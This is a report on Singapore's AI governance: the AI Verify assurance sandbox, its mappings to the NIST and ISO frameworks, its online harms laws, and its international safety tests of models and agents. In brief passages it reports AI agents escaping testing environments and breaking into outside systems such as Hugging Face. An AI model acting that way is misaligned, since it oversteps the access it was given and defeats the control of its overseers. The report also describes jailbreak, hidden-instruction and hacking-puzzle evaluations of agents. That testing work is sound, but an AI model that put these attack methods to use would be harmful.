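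For the gym agent, a tester could build a copy of the booking system, fill the class and ask the agent for a place. The agent should either add the user to the waitlist or say that the class is full. The tester would also check the log for any action that affected someone else's booking. As with the chatbot, one clean run is weak evidence, and an agent has many more ways to go wrong because each step changes what it can do next.

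Which copy of the system is tested also matters for safety, because agents can escape a testing environment. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had done so and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Singapore AISI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Singtel contributed to the kit.

### Who does the testing?

Many companies test their own systems, but IMDA also wants a market of independent testers. In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot that matched 17 companies and public bodies using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions. Most of the applications were for staff rather than customers, and 12 of the 17 kept a human in the loop.

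AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) shows that many of the tests were modest. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, although two used tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. The most common difficulty was finding or creating suitable test data, which affected 13 of the 17 cases. Ready-made benchmarks were of little use for questions about a company's own documents, so testers wrote new questions or had a language model generate them.

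The foundation drew four lessons from the pilot: test the risks that matter in context, expect to create test data, examine the steps inside an application as well as its output, and be careful when using language models as judges. Changi General Hospital's application, which summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care, shows why the internal steps matter. The original plan was to compare its final output with an expert's answer. The testing firm SoftServe added checks on whether the application had extracted the right facts and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guidelines. A general quality score might treat the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report as one detail among many, but an error in that number could make the whole summary useless.

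The pilot became the permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. Companies and testers choose each other through commercial discussions, complete the tests within three months and submit a case study for publication. More recent cases include a chatbot that advises junior doctors at Changi General Hospital and a Thai banking group's internal chatbot, which the tester Vulcan questioned in Thai, English and mixtures of the two.

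The sandbox tests applications, and AI Verify Foundation explicitly excludes "the underlying foundation models". This suits its purpose, since a hospital needs to know whether its chatbot gives the correct dose, and a general safety score for the model cannot show that. But the results give little information about what the model could do elsewhere. A customer service bot might refuse every question about weapons because a filter blocks the topic, even though the model behind it could answer in detail. Measuring what the model itself can do requires a different kind of test, a dangerous-capability assessment.

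Companies that wanted an outside tester also struggled to tell which firms were competent. EDB reported that there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm when Josephine Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026. The foundation now checks a firm's technical competence against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances, capacity and ability to do the work it advertises. Firms must commit to doing business in Singapore and apply for renewal each year.

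The first five accredited firms had all taken part in the 2025 pilot. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cautions that accreditation does not guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe, and that the client remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

### How far can a buyer trust the results?

The companies being tested control much of the process. In the pilot, each company decided which risks mattered most and tested only some of them. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results because they wanted to learn how testing works rather than judge the products. This probably encouraged companies to join, but it also means the pilot provides no evidence on how many of the 17 applications were safe.

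The argument for this arrangement is that companies know their own systems. A bank's compliance staff understand the rules on investment advice better than IMDA does, and a compulsory list of tests might make them spend time on irrelevant risks. That is a good reason to let companies add and adjust tests, but a weaker reason to let them leave out whatever they like. IMDA already recommends a small set of basic tests even for risks that a company considers minor. It could also ask every company that publishes a result to state which of the five risks it did not test for, and why.

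The lack of a general pass mark causes a similar problem. IMDA is right that a single pass mark would make little sense for both a poetry app and a medical chatbot, but there could still be separate ones for medical chatbots, hiring tools and other common uses. Without them, a buyer who hears that two products "passed" cannot tell which did better, or whether either did well. The Starter Kit also lets companies relax a threshold after testing, without outside approval, if they document their reasons.

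The government replies that standards take time. Andrews reports in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* that Teo said in July 2025 she hoped industry would help create "soft" standards that could become the basis for formal ones. IMDA is developing benchmarks on Singapore's law, general facts about the country and content that is unacceptable there, and it expects shared benchmarks to make applications easier to compare. Companies may also find the tests useful without a pass mark. Mohammed Rahim, a data executive at Standard Chartered, told Andrews that the pilot had let the bank compare its approach with those of outside parties.

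Testers also generally work for the companies whose products they test, so they may worry that reporting poor results will lose them a client. Financial auditors face the same conflict, and their clients still find audits worth paying for. But auditors usually work under legal duties and professional rules on independence, and AI testers have few equivalents. Britain has started to address this. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, includes plans for an AI assurance profession with a voluntary code of ethics.

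Singapore's accreditation programme helps in some ways. The AI Verify Foundation charges testers no fee, so it has no direct financial reason to accredit weak firms, and a firm that signs off on bad products risks its renewal. Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation lets testers prove both their competence and their independence, according to the foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. The claim about competence is better supported, because the published criteria do not mention independence from clients. The foundation also has ties to the industry. Resaro, one of the first five accredited firms, was a premier member of the foundation in January 2026. There is no sign of favouritism, but the foundation could reassure buyers by publishing rules on conflicts of interest and by choosing the tester itself when the stakes are high.

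## How do Singapore's frameworks map to the US NIST framework?

IMDA has worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on two tables, from 2023 and 2025, that match AI Verify to NIST's guidance on AI. A company can use these tables, known as crosswalks, to see which AI Verify checks are relevant to each part of the guidance, and so reuse its paperwork. The crosswalks do not commit either government to accept the other's test results.

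### The NIST framework

NIST, the US government's standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations in any sector. The framework covers harm to people, to organisations and to wider systems such as global finance, and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes each function.

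A bank that wants AI to score loan applications would "govern" by setting its policies on AI risk and deciding who answers for them. It would "map" by working out who will use the model, whom it could affect and what could go wrong, and then deciding whether to go ahead. It would "measure" by testing the model and tracking the risks, for example by comparing errors across groups of applicants. It would "manage" by choosing which risks to deal with first and assigning people and money to them.

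NIST's four functions are divided into 19 categories, many of which cover how the whole organisation runs. AI Verify is narrower, because it assesses a particular AI system and the practices around it. It also includes testing software, which NIST's framework does not.

### The 2023 crosswalk

Singapore and the US announced the first crosswalk between their frameworks in Washington in October 2023, at the opening meeting of a dialogue on critical and emerging technologies. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023) called it the first joint mapping either government had completed with another, and said it had made their frameworks "interoperable".

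The mapping that NIST (2023) published is only a three-page table with two columns. The left column lists the 19 NIST categories, and the right column gives the numbers of the relevant AI Verify checks, without their wording. One category can have many matches, and one check can appear under several categories. FPF explains that when the table cites a whole section of AI Verify, every check in that section is relevant.

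A match therefore means only that a check helps with a NIST category; completing the check may not satisfy that category. The table does not distinguish full matches from partial ones. On its *Crosswalk Documents* page, NIST cautions that listing a crosswalk does not mean it endorses the other framework or that either framework's coverage is comprehensive.

The crosswalk also leaves out AI Verify's software tests, since NIST has no testing software to match them with, but the test results can still be useful. FPF notes that NIST suggests comparing a system's performance across groups and names the difference in percentage points as one metric. A lender that found an 8-point gap between two groups of borrowers could file that result as evidence under "measure".

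### Example: a row about suppliers

Govern 6 matters to any company that buys AI instead of building it. NIST asks for policies and procedures that address the risks and benefits of other companies' software and data, along with other supply-chain issues. FPF's *Annex* (2024) quotes the matching AI Verify checks, and the current AI Verify checklist gives the evidence for each. The crosswalk does not divide the category into parts or grade the matches, so the last column here is a judgement.

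| What NIST asks a company to cover | Matching AI Verify checks | Evidence it could reuse | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party software | Test the supplier's accuracy claim; judge whether the model suits the task; consider how the system might fail and plan a backup | Test results; written assessment of the model; backup plan | Close |
| Third-party data | Check the data's quality, origin and legal compliance; ensure staff are competent | Record of where the data came from; compliance assessment; training records | Close |
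| Other supply-chain issues | Disclose the involvement of third parties in a privacy policy | The published policy | Weak |
| Policies and procedures for all of the above | No check on suppliers as a whole | The documents above, as a starting point | Partial |

Singapore's frameworks partly match NIST's. Suppose a hospital buys a model that reads scans. For AI Verify, the hospital tests the supplier's accuracy claim on its own scans and records what it has learned about the training data and the conditions in which the model performs badly. It can use the test results and these records for NIST's framework without changing them. But NIST's framework also calls for a policy that covers future suppliers, which the hospital would have to write separately.

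### The 2025 crosswalk for generative AI

In 2024 NIST published a profile that applies its framework to generative AI, with a list of suggested actions. IMDA released a crosswalk to this profile in May 2025, together with the edition of AI Verify that added generative AI. This crosswalk is far more detailed than the first. NIST (2025) lists 212 suggested actions, each with at least one matching AI Verify check.

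The coverage looks complete, but some of the matches must be loose. One check, on gathering feedback from people outside the company's development team, is matched to 19 different actions. It is one of the longer checks and includes advice on whom to ask and how to use their answers, but a single "yes" is weak evidence that a company has taken all 19 actions.

The two crosswalks also treat suppliers differently. The matches for the 17 generative AI actions under Govern 6 include checks on contracts, emergency plans, supply-chain security and other people's intellectual property, which fill several gaps in the 2023 row. They leave out the checks on whether the supplier's accuracy claim is true and whether the model suits the task, so a hospital that buys a chatbot should read both tables.

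The matching is more useful to a company that has finished AI Verify than to one that starts with NIST. IMDA started with NIST's actions and found AI Verify checks for each, so a company that has finished AI Verify can see how much of NIST's list it has covered. But none of the 212 actions has a match among AI Verify's reproducibility checks, and only one has a match under human oversight, so a company that starts with NIST would probably have to do most of the work in those two areas from scratch.

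### ISO, the G7 and ASEAN

Singapore has also mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers nine groups of controls in the standard. Some have obvious counterparts in AI Verify, such as the controls on informing users and reporting incidents, which match its transparency checks.

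The matches for three of the nine groups, on AI policy, resources and the use of AI systems, had very little substance. These groups match only AI Verify's "organisational considerations" section, and five months earlier FPF had marked items in that section as still in development.

The AI Verify Foundation also lists a mapping to the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The code sets out voluntary commitments for organisations that develop advanced AI, while AI Verify also serves companies that only use AI. The two overlap on matters such as public reporting. AI Verify now includes a check on whether companies have considered the misuse of a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence is a document describing the company's process, so a developer could complete the check without an outsider measuring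 what its model can do.

Singapore's own vocabulary has spread furthest in Southeast Asia. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics at a meeting in Singapore in February 2024. The voluntary guide adopts much of Singapore's 2020 framework, including its four areas of practice and its three levels of human involvement. A company that already follows Singapore's framework therefore has little need for a crosswalk to follow ASEAN's.

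### Are the mappings out of date?

The 2023 crosswalk is out of date as a reference table, mainly because of changes in Singapore, where IMDA renumbered AI Verify's checks in 2025. For example, the crosswalk's row on suppliers lists the check on third-party models as item 9.5, under accountability. In the AI Verify Foundation's current checklist, that check is item 9.9, and item 9.5 covers roles and responsibilities inside the company.

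The section on organisational considerations, which had matches for 6 of the 19 NIST categories, is also gone. Much of its content seems to have moved to accountability, which now has checks on AI policy, resources and choosing suppliers. Readers can still use the 2023 table by following the wording in FPF's annex instead of the numbers. The 2024 ISO crosswalk also uses the old numbering, while the 2025 crosswalk uses the current one.

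The US framework is changing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carried a notice that a revision was in progress. The category most at risk of deletion is Govern 3, which covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. In the 2023 crosswalk, it has matches under eight of AI Verify's eleven principles. If NIST deletes it, some of Singapore's fairness checks will have fewer counterparts in the US framework.

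NIST's terminology is also changing. An executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and NIST (2026) used the term throughout its November announcement of a draft report on attacks against AI agents. The new name makes the two countries' documents harder to read together, though it does not invalidate a crosswalk.

Both sides have since published guidance that neither crosswalk covers. In July 2026, NIST released draft templates for the information that companies publish about their AI systems, and Singapore published guidance on AI agents the same year.

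### Mapping and mutual recognition

Mapping can save a company some work. MDDI said in 2023 that the crosswalk would reduce compliance costs, though it gave no estimate. In 2025 Josephine Teo said the mapping would make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries, according to the AI Verify Foundation. But neither framework is legally binding, so the mapping mainly helps companies whose customers or head offices expect them to follow both. A multinational bank, for example, could avoid having two teams document the same model in different words.

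Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's test results or certificates as proof that a product meets its own requirements. Singapore already does this for the security of smart devices. In 2021, it and Finland agreed to recognise each other's cybersecurity labels, which spares manufacturers much of the cost of testing a device twice.

A similar agreement on AI would require the two governments to set requirements that a product can pass or fail, agree on how to test for them, and trust each other's testers. The crosswalks provide none of this. Neither NIST's framework nor AI Verify has a pass mark. The 2025 crosswalk includes some checks that call for technical tests, such as red teaming, but sets no standard for the results. An American agency that received an AI Verify report could tell which NIST categories the report was relevant to, but would have no duty to accept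 the findings.

FPF is more optimistic, and argues that the 2023 crosswalk opened the way to using the two frameworks interchangeably across borders. A shared language does help, because governments can hardly recognise each other's results before they agree on what they are testing. But agreeing on thresholds is harder. Two agencies can agree that both frameworks address fairness without agreeing on how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and a regulator would need to know that threshold before it could rely on a foreign test.

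ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to what mutual recognition needs, because independent bodies can certify a company against it. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* announced that its accreditation programme for the standard began in February 2025. A certificate would show that a company manages its AI in an orderly way, but not that a particular model is safe.

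Mapping the frameworks has spread Singapore's vocabulary less than might be expected, at least in the United States. If anything, NIST has influenced AI Verify more than AI Verify has influenced NIST. AI Verify's 2025 checklist uses NIST's term "test, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV) and recommends NIST's framework as a reference for security assessments.

International standards may give Singapore more influence. It has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI that draws on AI Verify and the Starter Kit for language models, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. The proposal covers benchmarks and red teaming, and is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. If countries adopted it, their testers would have a common method, which a crosswalk cannot provide.

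### Chinese standards

There seems to be no comparable mapping to a Chinese framework. NIST lists crosswalks to Singaporean, Japanese and South Korean guidelines, and the AI Verify Foundation lists mappings to NIST, ISO and the G7 code, but neither list includes a Chinese document.

China takes part in the international standards work. Indiplomacy reported that China and the United States were among more than 35 countries represented at the meeting where Singapore put forward its testing standard. A Chinese company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 could use the ISO crosswalk to find the related AI Verify checks, once it had allowed for the old numbering. That would help the company prepare its documents, but it would give Chinese regulators no reason to accept a test done in Singapore.

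## Why does Singapore regulate online harms by law but not AI in general?

Singapore passes binding laws where it can identify a harmful kind of online content and someone who can remove it. It has no comparable list of unacceptable ways to build or run AI systems, and relies on voluntary frameworks to guide how they are built and run. The online laws also cover AI-generated content, so a person who posts a deepfake may break the law even though the company that built the software has no general legal duty to test it.

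### The five laws

| Law | What triggers an order | Who decides | Maximum penalty for ignoring an order | AI-made content | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods act (2019) | A false statement of fact online, if a minister thinks an order is in the public interest | Any minister | Person: S$20,000 and 12 months in prison. Platform: S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day | Covered | In force |
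| Online safety amendments (2022) | Social media posts that promote suicide, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, terrorism or racial and religious tension | IMDA | S$1 million, or blocking of the service | Covered | In force |
| Online Criminal Harms Act (2023) | Reasonable suspicion of a link to a listed crime, with a lower threshold for scams and cyberattacks | The government | Fines or prison | Covered | In force |
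| Election deepfake ban (2024) | Realistic, digitally made or altered election advertising that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not | The Returning Officer, who runs the election | Social media company: S$1 million. Others: S$1,000 and 12 months in prison | Covered; generative AI named | In force, for election periods |
| Online safety relief act (2025) | A report of one of 13 harms, usually from the victim | The Commissioner of Online Safety | Person: S$20,000 and 12 months in prison. Company: S$500,000, plus S$50,000 a day | Covered; generative AI named | In force for 5 of the 13 harms |

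The terms for 2019, 2024 and 2025 are those of the bills as introduced: the Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill* (2019) and *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024), and the Singapore Government Gazette's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (2025). *OSRA, OCHA, POHA* (Koh, 2026) summarises the other two laws.

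The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) gives ministers the most discretion. It counts a statement as false even if it is only partly misleading, and its definition of the public interest includes preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. A minister can order the author to publish a correction or take the post down, even if the author believed the statement was true. Knowingly spreading a falsehood that is likely to damage the public interest is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten if the offender uses a bot or fake account to spread it faster.

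The election ban is much narrower. Josephine Teo told parliament that the government had considered temporarily banning all political deepfakes but decided this was unnecessary, because there is "nothing inherently wrong" with, for example, using AI to improve the background of a campaign video. Teo explained in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024) that the ban therefore targets misrepresentation of a candidate, whether it is made with AI or older editing software. Labelling such a video does not make it legal, since viewers may miss the label and others may remove it before resharing the video. Under the 2025 act, by contrast, a prominent AI label can keep a fake video from counting as a deepfake, because a reasonable person would no longer believe it.

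Suppose someone uses one AI video generator to make four fakes. A sexual video of a neighbour could lead to an order under the 2025 act. A video of a candidate promising to raise taxes could break the 2024 ban if it appeared during an election. A fake news report of a bank collapse could lead to a correction order under the 2019 act. A fake celebrity investment pitch could lead to an order under the 2023 act if officials suspected a scam. None of these laws sets rules for how the developer trains or tests the generator.

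### How often has Singapore used these powers?

The Online Safety Commission, which supports the commissioner, opened on 29 June 2026. Law minister Edwin Tong counted around 200 cases in its first month (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore's new Online Safety Commission has seen around 200 cases*). After two months, the total had passed 500 reports, most of them about harassment or doxxing, which means publishing someone's personal details to harm them (Zachariah, 2026, *500+ reports in 2 months*). More than 90% of the reports the commission referred to platforms had been resolved (Sardar, 2026, *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*).

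These figures count reports rather than orders, and they do not show how much of the content was made with AI. They do suggest that platforms usually cooperate once an official gets involved. The commission can also act quickly. In July someone complained about a TikTok post that linked a fitness instructor to a politician's resignation, and the commission had ordered its removal by the next morning (Koh, 2026, *Online safety watchdog orders removal of TikTok post*). Before the act, platforms often took five days or more to deal with harmful content, according to Digital Watch's *New law aims to make the internet safer in Singapore*.

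The commissioner, Francis Ng, has spoken publicly about one case of AI sextortion, or blackmail using sexual images. A better-documented case shows a gap in the law. AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) describes a content creator, Renae Cheng, who had spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos that showed a stranger kissing and groping her. Her harasser, who lived abroad, also sent rape and death threats.

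The rules on intimate images already cover realistic AI fakes, but only if they show nudity, underwear or a private act such as sex, so videos of kissing and groping may fall outside them. "Inauthentic material abuse" fits better, but the Ministry of Law's *Annex Proposed New Law to Empower Victims of Online Harms* leaves that category to a later phase. Until then, a victim in Cheng's position would probably have to report the videos as harassment. Her harasser's location matters less because the commissioner can send the order to TikTok.

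### Why the difference?

*The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act*, from Singapore's Ministry of Law, explains that the government regulates online harms by law because harmful content can spread widely before anyone can stop it. A takedown order suits this problem well because there is a victim, a post and someone who can delete it. When an AI model might cause harm in some future product, regulators have no equally specific action to order.

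Singapore sometimes legislates before harm occurs. It banned election deepfakes after studying elections abroad and judging what could happen at home. Its online harms laws forbid content that officials can recognise when they see it. For a deepfake, they ask whether a reasonable person would believe it, which they can answer without a benchmark. A law that required AI models to be "safe" would need an agreed way to measure safety, and the testing standards are still immature.

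Protecting investment is also part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Singapore threatens Meta, Google and TikTok with fines and blocking even though it wants to keep these companies. Still, deleting a post takes a platform almost no effort, while a rule on how to train or test a model could delay a product or keep it out of Singapore. The fines are also small for companies of this size. When members of parliament asked whether S$1 million was enough to deter a social media company, Teo replied that it matched other Singaporean laws and that a penalty would also hurt the company's reputation.

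Domestic political control explains the 2019 act better than it explains the others. A law that lets any minister act to protect confidence in the government is useful to whichever government is in power. It is harder to see a political motive in rules on child abuse images or stalking, or in the election ban, which also protects opposition candidates and which members of parliament supported unanimously. Ministers seeking political control would also have little need for a general AI law, because they can already order corrections to political falsehoods, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

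Singapore's limited leverage over foreign developers helps explain why it regulates online content but not AI development. The government can fine a foreign platform and, if the platform refuses to comply, tell local internet providers to block the service. That threat is credible against a website full of stolen photos, but much less so against an AI model that Singapore's banks and hospitals depend on. Blocking the model also would not reveal how the developer trained it.

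Yet many of the companies that deploy AI are in Singapore, and the government could easily require a local bank to test its loan model. Weak leverage therefore cannot explain why no general law requires these companies to test their AI. Better explanations are that the tests are immature, that the government prefers to regulate through sector regulators, and that it wants Singapore to be an attractive place to deploy AI. Only the first of these reasons should weaken as testing improves.

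### How much discretion do officials have?

The text of the 2019 act gives critics good grounds for concern. An author who objects to an order must first ask the minister responsible for it to change or cancel it. Only if the minister refuses can the author appeal to the High Court, which can set the order aside on just three grounds: the author did not communicate the statement, the statement was true or was not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. The court cannot set an order aside for being unnecessary or disproportionate. The order normally stays in force during the appeal.

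The act has real safeguards. A court can still decide whether a statement was false, which is the central question in most disputes. A correction order leaves the original post online, so readers can compare it with the correction. The bill provides for an alternate authority during elections, when a minister's conflict of interest would be greatest. But a minister still decides which falsehoods to correct, and nothing obliges ministers to correct those that help the government.

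Members of parliament raised similar worries about the election ban in 2024. Yip Hon Weng and others asked for assurances of impartiality, and He Ting Ru of the opposition Workers' Party and others asked what people could do about a wrongful takedown. Teo answered that the same criteria apply to every candidate, that officials do not consider whether a fake helps or hurts the person it depicts, and that the public would learn of any orders. Anyone who thinks a takedown was wrong can take evidence to the Returning Officer and then seek judicial review. A candidate who makes a false complaint can lose their seat. The ban is better designed than the 2019 act, although the election may be over before a court rules.

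The 2025 act moves further from ministerial control. Squire Patton Boggs' *Singapore's Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* notes that the commissioner, unlike Australia's online safety regulator, can act only after receiving a report. People can ask the commissioner to reconsider a decision and then appeal to a separate committee. The rules on stirring up disproportionate harm against a person exempt calls for a politician's removal. But the bill excludes public agencies from the people and platforms that can receive the commissioner's orders, so a victim could not use it to make a ministry take down a harmful post.

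### Is the voluntary approach to AI changing?

Teo's comparison of AI to civil aviation is the clearest sign that the government expects more regulation in the long run. She made it on LinkedIn on 17 September 2026, five days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. Lee reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had accessed outside systems during testing or after escaping it.

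Airlines must follow safety rules, so the comparison implies that some AI rules will eventually be compulsory. According to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026), Teo also said that civil aviation would never have grown without such assurances. This treats regulation as necessary for growth, whereas the usual argument in Singapore is that light rules attract business.

Teo's near-term plans were closer to Singapore's existing approach. She said the safeguards for advanced AI were "still taking shape" and needed more research and testing. In the meantime, Singapore would improve its tests, strengthen its ability to evaluate advanced models and give companies practical guidance. She cited AI Verify, the Singapore AISI and the voluntary frameworks as examples.

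Jasmin Lau was just as cautious in November about a national registry of AI agents. The government seems to have changed its long-term view of AI regulation more than its policy for the next year or two. If it does legislate, the online laws suggest it will start with uses whose harms are easy to identify, such as AI agents that make payments, and leave model training until later.

### How quickly could Singapore enact treaty duties?

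Singapore can pass a law within weeks once ministers have a bill ready.

| Law | Bill introduced | Days until parliament passed it | Days from introduction until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods act | 1 April 2019 | 37 | 184 |
| Election deepfake ban | 9 September 2024 | 36 | 135 |
| Online safety relief act | 15 October 2025 | 21 | 257, for five harms |

Digital Policy Alert's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act including content moderation authority governance* and its entry on the election ban give the dates when the first two laws took effect. *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025*, from Singapore's Ministry of Law (2026), gives the dates for the third.

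Preparing a bill takes longer. Parliament appointed a committee to study online falsehoods in January 2018, more than a year before the bill, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019*. The public consultation on the 2025 act closed almost ten months before that bill appeared, according to the firm's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill passed*. Plans can also be delayed. Teo said in 2024 that IMDA aimed to introduce a code in 2025 on manipulated content outside elections, but Koh's summary of June 2026 lists only codes on general online safety and app stores.

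A treaty on AI would probably follow a similar timetable, with a year or more of preparation, a few weeks in parliament and several months to set up the body that enforces it. A law implementing it could copy features of the 2025 act. Ministers can add new kinds of harm to the act by regulation, and an AI law could similarly let them update a list of restricted activities without another vote. The commissioner can also demand information from people outside Singapore, and ignoring an order is an offence even if it happens abroad.

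A law against training certain AI models would be much harder to enforce than to pass. An official can judge whether a post breaks the rules by looking at it, but cannot tell from outside a data centre whether someone inside is training a prohibited model. Finding out would take inspectors, technical evidence and access to company records, so Singapore's export-control law may be a better template than its online laws. The penalties would also have to be much larger, since a S$1 million fine would hardly deter a developer that spends billions on a model.

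## Can Singapore assess the dangerous capabilities of frontier models?

Singapore has some of the skills it would need, but it has not shown that it can assess a frontier model's dangerous capabilities on its own. The Singapore AISI's published studies test whether models behave safely in different languages and whether AI agents protect private data. It does not seem to have published a study measuring how much a frontier model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

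Most of Singapore's tests measure how well a model's safeguards work, such as how reliably it refuses harmful requests. A dangerous-capability assessment measures what the model could do if it did not refuse. A model with weak safeguards can still be fairly harmless if its answers aren't good enough to help anyone cause harm.

### What has Singapore tested?

Much of the work takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI safety institutes and similar government offices. By February 2025 Singapore was co-leading the network's work on testing, according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* (2025). Singapore has also run a study with South Korea and a contest for people who try to break AI applications.

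| Test | Models | Languages | Tasks | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-language safeguard test | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | About 700 prompts, most of them in every language | One AI model, checked by people |
| Third joint exercise: data leaks and fraud | Two, unnamed | 9 | 156 per language | Two AI models, checked by people |
| Third joint exercise: cyberattacks | Two open models, unnamed | Not a language test | 119 hacking puzzles | Automatic scoring; AI and human review of logs |
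| Singapore–Korea study of data leaks | Three, unnamed | Not a language test | 12 office and customer service tasks | One AI model; people checked a 10% sample |
| 2026 red-teaming challenge | SEA-LION v4 and Gemma 3 | English and 12 others | 7 applications to break | Automatic check for a hidden text |

### Safeguards in ten languages

The ten-language test covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes translated English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the prompts on Moonshot and sent the answers to the other institutes, which marked those in languages they knew.

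*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. But on privacy, English scored about 8 percentage points below the best of the other languages for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

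The AI grader's reliability also varied by language. It disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The disagreements usually arose because the grader accepted an answer for its opening warning and missed the harmful advice that followed. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The model explained what the test would require and suggested getting legal advice. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

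Human marking also had problems. Canada's reviewers translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers under Canadian law. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired in Canada, so a prompt meant to elicit copyright infringement did not test for it. Most languages also had few reviewers, and the results come from a single run.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya's institute marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers, but Singapore built the tools and ran the models, and there is no record that Kenya had direct access to them. The label seems harsh, since the institutes discussed the harm categories together and Singapore put the datasets online. But Kenya did depend on Singapore, and Singapore would be in the same position if it relied on another country's institute to test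 for dangerous capabilities.

### Agents, data leaks and fraud

The third joint exercise moved from chatbots to agents. It was meant to align how the institutes test agents, according to *International joint testing exercise* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to the Singapore AISI. Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud, and UK AISI led the part on cyberattacks.

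In Singapore's part, an agent could pass by refusing a malicious task, ignoring a hostile instruction hidden in its material, or completing an innocent task without causing harm. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 46% for a larger closed model and 23% for a smaller open one. The larger model's highest pass rate in any language was 57%. Each language had 156 tasks, run once, so a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and small differences between languages could be due to chance.

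Some agents avoided causing harm only because they were incompetent. Canada's reviewers found that agents which started on a harmful task often completed it in English but got only partway in Farsi, because they had trouble with the translated tools. The reviewers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A safety score can therefore fall because a model has improved, so testers need to measure ability and safety separately.

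The AI graders did worse on agents than on chatbots. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. They were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the human reviewers.

### The cyber tests

The British-led part of the exercise came closer to a dangerous-capability assessment. The testers gave two open models ten attempts each at 119 "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text on a practice computer.

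The choice of puzzles affected the agents' success more than anything else the testers varied. One set of 40, written at a professional level, was much harder than the other 79. Changing the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process barely helped, although one agent often ran out of its allowance on the hard puzzles. The testers concluded that this agent was using its allowance unproductively.

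UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran these tests, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse them. Seah and colleagues list no role for Singapore. Singapore was leading the other half of the exercise, but it missed a chance to practise the kind of testing it has published least about.

### One set of tasks, two laboratories

Singapore and South Korea then studied how agents handle private data when nobody is attacking them. Each institute designed six tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or booking a flight. The institutes agreed on the scenarios and marking criteria but built their testing systems separately. Each ran three agents ten times on each of the 12 tasks, making 720 runs.

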